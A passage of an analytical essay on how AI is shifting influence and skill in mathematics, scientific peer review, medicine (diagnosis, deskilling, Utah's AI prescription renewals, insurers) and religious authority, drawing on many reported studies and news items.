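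Competition makes it harder to take the time to understand new results. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript on the same hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on it for twelve years without AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Vakil's group had planned to spend another year polishing the manuscript and showing it to experts, but abandoned the plan that day. If Masullo's argument holds up, it may be the more useful of the two because he can explain it.

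### Choosing problems and judging importance

People still choose most of the problems. OpenAI decided which problems to give its model, and Aaronson notes that the company published the results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

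Choosing a problem also involves defining it precisely. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026), so an AI that works through the list is answering questions as he framed them. A newer site, Left to Solve, lists 57,410 open problems and invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one. According to its home page, "a proof checker, not a person" decides what counts as solved, but somebody still had to judge each problem worth listing.

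AI has also begun to judge how important problems are. Leech and colleagues assessed the importance of OpenAI's release partly by counting how many of its problems appeared in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), and found 90. Language models produce that ranking by comparing problems two at a time, so AI both solved the problems and rated how much they mattered. ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus. The count by djbinder avoids this difficulty because it relies on mentions in papers, nearly all of them written by people. It would lose that advantage if AI wrote most of the literature.

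If AI did come to choose the questions as well, mathematicians would have little power to stop it. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that anyone may solve open problems and that a ban would be unenforceable, since anyone with a subscription will soon have similar capabilities. He is probably right, so a strike by mathematicians would achieve very little. They lack the leverage the London jury had in 1670, because prosecutors needed the jury's verdict but OpenAI did not need a mathematician's consent to prove a theorem.

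Mathematicians still control jobs, prizes and their own attention, which can give them some influence. In August 2026 students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic had agreed to give $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI matched it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that some 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against the event, fearing that it would produce a flood of poor papers and that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. After Tao and a colleague got the two sides talking, the students decided to look for better proofs of old results instead. Neither company stayed on as a sponsor, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao took their place. The event was small, but the protest changed which questions people and AI worked on.

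### Peer review and AI-written papers

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. No program can confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure, or that a laboratory ran the experiment it describes. The usual check before publication is peer review, in which a few researchers read a paper and advise the editor or conference on whether to accept it.

Some of these reviewers now let AI write their reports. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews from four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The estimate came from comparing the vocabulary of reviews written before ChatGPT with that of reviews generated by AI, then calculating which mixture of the two best matched the new reviews. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. The proportion has probably grown since.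 *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, had examined about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large AI conference, and classed 21% as entirely AI-generated. People who review for AI conferences are presumably among the keenest users of AI, so the proportion may be quite different in other fields.

These figures don't show whether AI changes which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona and colleagues, 2024) tested this at ICLR's 2024 meeting. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those that received an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than comparable papers that did not. The effect is modest, but it suggests that some papers were accepted because a reviewer used AI.

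AI can also help reviewers without replacing them. In a randomised trial covering some 20,000 reviews for ICLR's 2025 meeting, Thakkar and colleagues privately gave some reviewers AI-generated suggestions for improving vague or mistaken comments. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. They had already read the papers and formed their own opinions, just as the Pakistani judges had formed theirs when they asked JudgeGPT only for help with writing.

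AI-written text is common in scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) tracked word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Words that language models favour, such as "delves", suddenly became far more common after ChatGPT appeared. The paper estimated from the size of this increase that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. An abstract that AI has polished may still report excellent work, so the estimate is weak evidence of who did the research.

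A greater danger for peer review is the number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), analysed about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They found that researchers who started using AI to write went on to produce 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. They also found that elaborate prose, once a sign of better work, had become a sign of worse work in AI-assisted papers. Editors can therefore no longer use good writing as a quick guide to quality. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that submissions to the preprint site arXiv doubled in under a year in some areas of mathematics, but that the value of the extra work is hard to judge. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) compares the flood of papers to a cyberattack on an already overloaded system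 and asserts that quality has fallen significantly.

Like the officials with 200,000 files, reviewers have more to read than they can manage, and AI review is the easiest way to keep up. A field might adopt it reluctantly and find a few years later that researchers are writing mainly to pass AI review.

### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, is the largest study of how AI affects the direction of research. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers described research that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

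To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space in which papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how much of that space equal-sized samples covered. AI-assisted research covered 4.63% less than other research. It also led to 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that cite the same work also cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers towards established topics and away from new ones.

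The individual gains may be overstated, because ambitious scientists with large budgets are probably quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the AI in the data is older and narrower than today's language models, which may have a different effect. OpenAI's October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and at a few hundred dollars per problem, AI can work on questions that no specialist has had time for.

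Still, the narrowing fits the argument about lost influence fairly well. Each scientist in the study had good reasons to use AI, and those who used it seem to have done well in their careers. Nobody decided that science as a whole should study a narrower range of topics. A contraction of under 5% is hardly a crisis, and a funding agency that noticed it could pay for work on neglected topics. But the agency would need people who could recognise those topics, which takes more than knowing which papers get cited.

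### Instruments, large collaborations and access

One could object that science outgrew individual understanding long ago. Thousands of physicists sign the papers of ATLAS, an experiment at the particle collider near Geneva, and none of them could check every component. Astronomers rely on telescopes they could not build. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, and some mathematicians complained that this wasn't a real proof. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians look at what neighbouring sciences have been through, and McBurnett thinks mathematics is only now making a transition that physics and biology made generations ago.

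This seems right as a point about trust. Lean is an instrument in the same sense as a telescope. People can test it on theorems they already know, compare it with other checkers, and write a new one if they distrust them all. Someone who accepts the results of ATLAS has no good reason to reject the Riemann proof for being too long to read.

The comparison is weaker for understanding. Nobody understands the whole of ATLAS, but each part has someone who understands it and can explain it to colleagues. For most of the 17 million lines, there is nobody to ask except an AI. Appel and Haken knew why their method worked, even though they had a computer check the cases. AI has also begun to choose what to study and to referee papers on the results, which a telescope doesn't do.

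Large collaborations also give many people leverage. ATLAS could not continue if most of its physicists refused to work on it, and they have to agree on what to look for. OpenAI's October results needed a model, some computing power and a short prompt for each problem. If such research replaced the work of large teams, far fewer people would have that leverage.

The best counterargument is that AI gives more people access to knowledge. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers in Lean, which used to take specialists months or years. In Kusumegi's study, output rose most among researchers with Asian names working in Asia, probably because AI writes the fluent English that journals expect. Both changes give more influence to people who used to be at the margins of science.

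A subscription gives people less control than a library does, because the company can change or withdraw the model. OpenAI made its October proofs public, but Leech and colleagues note that it released the prompts for only ten of them. The low cost could still benefit the public. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, which is no more than many ordinary research grants. A government could list its own questions, for instance about neglected diseases, and pay to have AI work on the parts that don't need a laboratory. In October 2026, though, it would have had to ask OpenAI first, because nobody else had the model.

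## Medicine: diagnosis, prescribing and the loss of clinical skill

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Catching a wrong diagnosis takes somebody who is watching the patient and knows enough to suspect it.

In another invented case, a 58-year-old bus driver in Utah, who takes tablets for high blood pressure, notices blood in the toilet. He asks a chatbot about it, then sees a doctor, who sends him for a colonoscopy. He also has to renew his blood-pressure prescription, and his insurer has to agree to pay. By 2026 AI could play a part in each of these steps.

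### The first question

Chatbots have become a common first source of health information. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a March 2026 poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had used one for this purpose in the past year. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), about a quarter said they used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms. Nearly everyone who used them for health found the information helpful, though people who get bad advice don't always find out.

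In a Gallup survey from late 2025, described in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), more than half of these people said they used AI before or after seeing a doctor. But of those who had used it in the past month, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they could not afford one.

A chatbot may determine whether a doctor ever hears about the driver's bleeding, even though it can't order a colonoscopy and he doesn't have to do what it suggests. If it tells him that haemorrhoids are the most likely cause, which is often true, he may stay at home. It could also persuade a man who is too embarrassed to raise the subject with a person to book an appointment that week. Medical records would not show how often either happens.

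### The consultation

The driver does book an appointment. Software records the conversation and drafts the doctor's note, which she then corrects, as doctors did at the companies Armstrong and Shah studied. Most doctors will be glad to type less, but the specialist, the insurer and perhaps one day a court will all rely on the note. If the driver mentions his father's bowel cancer while putting on his coat and the note leaves it out, they will all think he has no family history of the disease.

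His doctor is better placed to catch this than the head of planning was to notice the missing kitchen, because she was in the room. She loses that advantage if she checks twenty notes at the end of the day, or if AI interviews the patients before she sees them. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI in their care.

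### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Goh and colleagues tested whether AI helps with diagnosis by giving 50 doctors six difficult written cases and letting half of the doctors use GPT-4, a model from 2023. Graders scored the reasoning without knowing who had used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

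The doctors had access to a model that was better than they were at this task, but it hardly helped them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. Written cases also make AI look better than it would with real patients, because somebody has already extracted the relevant facts. But GPT-4 did help doctors in a second trial by the same group, on treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it and roughly matched the model alone.

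AI has helped more in reading scans. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

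Sánchez's explanation for the difference is plausible but untested. A radiologist can check a spot that AI marks on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis that AI proposes takes much the same reasoning as making one.

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnoses can make the results worse. Suppose the AI gets 92 diagnoses in 100 right and the doctor has the last word. If she corrects half of the eight mistakes, four more patients get the right diagnosis. But if she also rejects one in ten of the correct answers, about nine patients lose the right diagnosis, and the total falls to about 87. To improve on the AI, she must wrongly reject fewer than one correct answer in 23. If the AI got 99 right and she still corrected half its mistakes, the limit would be about one in 200.

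The better AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor's veto does harm on average. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the veto will preserve human influence. A hospital could have to choose between keeping doctors in control and keeping more patients alive, and most patients would want it to save more lives.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. Sánchez also describes ten British breast-screening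 readers whose median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI prompts, apparently because the lack of a mark reassured them.

Training may not stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which 44 doctors who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI still reasoned less accurately when shown AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

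A hospital therefore has to discourage doctors both from overruling good advice and from accepting bad advice, and a remedy for one will tend to make the other worse. In one narrow field, screening for eye disease caused by diabetes, regulators have allowed AI to do the specialist's job. Since 2018 American clinics have been able to use a system that reports a result without a specialist reading the image. In the 900-person trial behind it, the system caught 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared 91% of the people who did not have the disease.

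### The colonoscopy study

Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. In medicine, the most discussed evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes any on the spot. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can mark anything suspicious in the video with a box. A pooled analysis of 44 trials, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), found that AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

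*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without the AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres had introduced it in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors carried out without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had worked in the profession for an average of almost 28 years.

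However, nobody had randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI. The patients were also somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which Zhou considers an important gap. Busy doctors who hurry will find fewer adenomas, with or without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

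The detection rate on days when the AI was on is hard to explain by lost skill alone. It was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, though that gap could be chance. If the AI had worked as well as it did in trials, the rate should have been well above 28.4%. Either the doctors had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it, or something else, such as the heavier workload, had lowered detection both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas detected, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

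Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
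|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it, and the beginners' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A few beginners performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. Those who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the rest stayed about the same, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). As Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors usually improve over three years anyway, and this could hide some deskilling.

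The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not forgotten how to find adenomas, and a hospital could reverse the decline by switching the AI off for a while. Together, the three studies are weak evidence that AI destroys skills that doctors already have.

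### When nobody can do the task

The doctors in all three studies had learned colonoscopy without AI, or had at least begun to. The greater worry is about doctors who never learn to work unaided. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which is broadly optimistic about AI in medicine, accepts that early-career doctors could fail to acquire skills they would once have gained through practice. *Ontological deskilling* describes the same mechanism, in which trainees lose chances to repeat a task, make mistakes and be corrected. The 44% cut in the Swedish radiologists' reading helped the budget but reduced their practice by the same proportion.

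In this way, AI that doctors delegate work to can end up replacing them without any change in the rules. A hospital that uses AI to find adenomas can safely cancel the contract only while its doctors can still find them unaided. Once they lose that skill, the hospital still has the legal right to cancel, but doing so would mean missing cancers.

Suppose a specialty stops teaching doctors to work without AI today, careers last 35 years, and doctors' ages are evenly spread. The share of specialists who could still work without AI would fall to 71% after ten years, 43% after twenty and zero after thirty-five. Hospitals would therefore have a couple of decades to resume this teaching, far longer than a company has when it is losing customers to a faster rival. Towards the end of that period, though, the only people able to teach the skill would be close to retirement.

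Losing a skill is not always bad. Doctors today are probably worse than doctors two generations ago at diagnosing heart disease with a stethoscope, yet patients are better off because ultrasound shows the heart directly. But somebody in the hospital still understands what the ultrasound shows. A hospital could protect unaided skill by switching the AI off on random days. The Polish centres did this, and nobody could have measured the decline there otherwise.

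### Renewing a prescription in Utah

On 6 January 2026, Utah began a programme that uses AI to decide whether to renew patients' prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the United States to let AI legally take part in such decisions. The company Doctronic runs the system, which asks patients about their health before deciding.

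*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a programme that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, and the AI must pass certain cases to a human.

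The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first of the programme's three phases. The pilot was still in that phase when the state published five months of results in May, so headlines about AI prescribing without a doctor describe where the programme is heading rather than how it worked at that point. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors had agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were still involved but "the AI is still doing all the work".

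So out of every 100 requests, the AI approved 72, and doctors objected to six or seven of those approvals. Without the doctors, those six or seven patients would have got their tablets, though this might have done little harm. According to an update about three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements as worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But the sample was small, and the doctors worked for the company whose product they were judging. The state has since begun its own review. Outside testers found ways to manipulate the system, though the office thinks ordinary users are unlikely to come to harm. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

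The disagreements show that the doctors are reading at least some of what they sign. There will be no such evidence once the pilot moves to its next stage and doctors stop reviewing each case.

Utah's experience also shows the risk of relying on rules that reserve work for people. State and federal law did not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The legislature had created the AI office in 2024 and given it the power to make such exceptions, so legislators did not need to vote on this one. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them. They wrote to the office in April. By July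 they wanted the pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026), but they could not stop it themselves.

But the waiver is temporary and the state can change its terms, so this is delegation in the full sense. The AI system should also be compared with how renewals usually work. A doctor with a crowded inbox may approve one in seconds, without asking the driver anything. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing health record, and compares this with what clinicians normally know when they renew a drug. If the system asks the driver about new symptoms and he mentions the bleeding, he might get more attention than his doctor would have given him.

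### The insurer's decision

The insurer decides whether the driver's care was medically necessary before paying for it. Insurers had automated much of this work before language models became useful. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses to help them reject more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. Families of patients have also sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off nursing care that doctors had recommended. The company says the tool only guides its staff.

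Several states now require a clinician to decide whether to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. That rule alone might not have prevented what ProPublica described, since a doctor signed each of Cigna's refusals. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, also requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment on each refusal and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This is a better rule, but a regulator would need something like the timing data from Cigna to enforce it.

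These laws generally leave insurers free to let software approve care. That seems sensible, because a wrongful refusal hurts a patient more than paying for an unnecessary scan hurts an insurer. Patients can appeal refusals but rarely do. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older Americans, fewer than 12% of refused requests led to an appeal in 2023, but more than 80% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. AI can now draft an appeal in a minute, which might give patients more influence over insurers than any of the new laws.

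Patients cannot appeal against a decision they never hear about. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm used each patient's predicted future costs to estimate how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, the algorithm rated Black patients healthier than they were. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The case closely fits Christiano's 2019 worry about institutions pursuing whatever is easy to measure, and the software was far simpler than today's AI. But outside researchers found the fault, and people could correct it.

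### Who answers for a mistake

If a doctor misses a patient's cancer, the patient can sue her, and the licensing board can end her career by revoking her licence. The board has no such power over software. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so an injured patient might get compensation, but no one would risk losing a licence. Licensing therefore gives hospitals a practical reason to keep a person in charge.

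Holding a doctor liable doesn't give her a reason to disagree with the AI. Courts usually judge a doctor's care by what other competent doctors would have done. As Sánchez explains, using AI is not yet customary, so a doctor can get into trouble either for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Once most doctors use AI, following it will be customary, and a doctor who wrongly overrules it will find it hard to defend herself in court. Liability could then keep doctors answerable for their judgment while making it risky for them to exercise it. Judges don't face this pressure, because a litigant can't sue a judge for a bad ruling.

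The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and says the reason can't be that the AI made it. These records would help courts and show how often doctors disagree with the AI. But the average primary-care visit in the United States lasts less than twenty minutes, which leaves little time to write down reasons, and doctors could have AI write them instead.

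Doctors may also lack the information to disagree with a program. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alarms were false. A doctor who sees one alarm at a time can't work out these error rates. Hospitals could give doctors the program's track record at little cost.

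### Where doctors are scarce

The comparison so far has been with a patient who can see a doctor, but many people can't. When someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic uses AI, it isn't displacing anyone. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries.

The evidence that AI can reduce clinical errors is promising. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their work in the background made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two organisations were assessing their own product and clinics, but the design is good because the clinicians reached their own view before the AI commented.

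Patients may also gain control over their care. Respondents in the Pew survey used chatbots to understand laboratory results and to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. A patient who already understands the results can ask why the doctor ruled out another treatment. In the past, it was mostly well-educated patients who had this kind of explicit control. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* finds slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. This could be because AI gives them something valuable, or because they have no doctor to tell them when it is wrong.

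For these patients, requiring a doctor to approve everything could mean no treatment at all, so the case for human control is much weaker in rural Kenya than in Stockholm. In the longer term, a health ministry that can serve a district with nurses and AI may see less reason to train doctors. The district would not lose any skills it already had, but it would depend on whoever supplies the model. The ministry could reduce that dependence by using downloadable models and spending part of the savings on medical schools.

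## Religion: scripture, preaching and who may speak for a tradition

Physical evidence can't show whether a rabbi is right about the Sabbath the way it can show whether a diagnosis is right, so believers mostly have to decide whom to trust. Yuval Harari expects AI to do especially well in religions based on books. According to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026), he argued at Davos that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and gives people authority only because they learn those words. He said that AI, unlike any human, can remember every Jewish book, and asked what happens to such a religion when "the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI".

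According to the reply in Public Discourse, an expert never had to remember every word, only where to look. The essay strengthens Harari's case by adding that AI also connects sources and raises hard questions, so it might plausibly become what Jews call the *gadol hador*, the greatest scholar of a generation. But on the essay's account, Harari still has to assume that religion consists mainly of words, that expertise means mastery of texts, and that authority goes to the greatest expert.

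The last assumption is the weakest. In a story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. A stream flows backwards to support him, and finally a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. By that reasoning, an AI presumably could not overrule the majority either, however well it knew the texts.

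In other traditions, authority comes from something other than knowing the most scripture. A Catholic priest gets it from ordination and a Hindu guru from a line of teachers, while a Quaker meeting looks for a shared sense of where the Spirit is leading.

### Rabbinic rulings

Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* distinguishes between looking up Jewish law and ruling on it, as a rabbi called a *posek* does. On one traditional view, when a family asks a rabbi whether a chicken is kosher, the ruling gives the chicken a status it did not have before, which is why a second rabbi may not permit what the first has forbidden. On this view, the ruling is a performative in J. L. Austin's sense, and an AI does not make such a ruling by quoting the right passage.

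According to Scribe Quarterly, a rabbi's authority to rule on Jewish law comes partly from the rabbi's teachers and partly from a record of good reasoning. Orthodox rabbis also expect years of apprenticeship, and the Talmud calls a man who has studied without an apprenticeship an ignoramus. Some add that God helps a sincere rabbi to rule correctly. In one story, scholars in eighteenth-century Prague tried to embarrass Rabbi Yechezkel Landau with invented cases, and he got one wrong. He said he knew at once that the case was not real, because God's help comes only when somebody needs an answer. If he was right, an AI's outscoring every rabbi on test questions would be little evidence that it could rule better on real cases.

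Some Jewish thinkers disagree, arguing that a ruling is usually an attempt to find the correct answer, so the only question is when AI will be good enough. This argument is quite persuasive for everyday questions that a rabbi answers by looking in a book. It is less persuasive if the ruling itself changes the status of something, such as whether a chicken is kosher.

Rabbis who accept AI tend to let it search and draft but not decide. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that the Israeli rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on religious law. His reason, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Может ли нейросеть заменить раввина?* (2026), is that a ruling also depends on the personal and spiritual qualities of whoever gives it. In 2019 the Conservative movement's law committee approved a similar position by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who concluded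 that AI may help people make momentous decisions but a human must remain responsible for them. On drafting, the Reform movement's CCAR Responsa Committee says in *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* that a rabbi may use AI to create a poem but may not hide its part in the work. The committee suggests the label "Written by AI with input from Rabbi Ploni", where "Ploni" is Hebrew for "so-and-so".

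### Islamic fatwas

A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* notes that a fatwa carries weight but is not legally binding. A Muslim who dislikes one mufti's answer can often ask another, so a fatwa is more like a doctor's advice than a court's judgment.

In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, argues that being able to generate an answer does not give AI the authority to issue a fatwa. He worries most about marriage. A husband might ask a chatbot whether his divorce has taken effect and act on the answer immediately, whereas a scholar would first ask what had happened and perhaps try to reconcile the couple. AI might also combine opinions from different schools of law into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept. He also argues that a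 mufti, unlike a machine, is accountable before God for a ruling. ‘Ayyad is happy for AI to serve as "a servant of knowledge, not an authority over it", by finding sources, translating them and helping people work out what to ask.

About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) gives another reason based on the *isnad*, the chain of narration that traces religious knowledge back through reliable scholars. Muslim scholars traditionally judged each person in a chain on memory and honesty. AI would do well on memory, but it is unclear what would count as evidence of its good character.

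Official bodies want muftis to use AI and the public to be careful with it. In August 2025, delegations from more than 80 countries met in Cairo and recommended training muftis in AI, building AI tools for fatwas, and warning people about AI answers that nobody has reviewed, according to *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025) from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta. Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports a stricter ruling from January 2026 that forbids Muslims to rely on AI alone to interpret the Quran. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI in general under six conditions. It does not mention fatwas, but it recommends studying whether AI could have legal personality.

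Shweiki, Al-Ahmad and Samhan (2025) hold that a robot may already relay fatwas and could one day become a mufti. Governments have also experimented with AI fatwas, with little success so far. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that the United Arab Emirates dropped its Virtual Ifta programme within two years, and that Egypt's interest in AI fatwas worsened an existing quarrel between the state and religious leaders over who controls clerical work. The clerics had reason to worry, because a government that runs the fatwa software needs the agreement of fewer muftis.

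### Catholic sacraments and teaching

Catholic sacraments leave the least room for AI. Only an ordained priest can consecrate the bread and wine or absolve sins in confession. Using the wrong words can also make a sacrament invalid. In 2020 Matthew Hood, a priest in Detroit, discovered from a family video that the deacon at his baptism had said "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you". The Vatican had just declared such baptisms invalid, so Hood had never validly become a priest, and the archdiocese had to baptise and ordain him.

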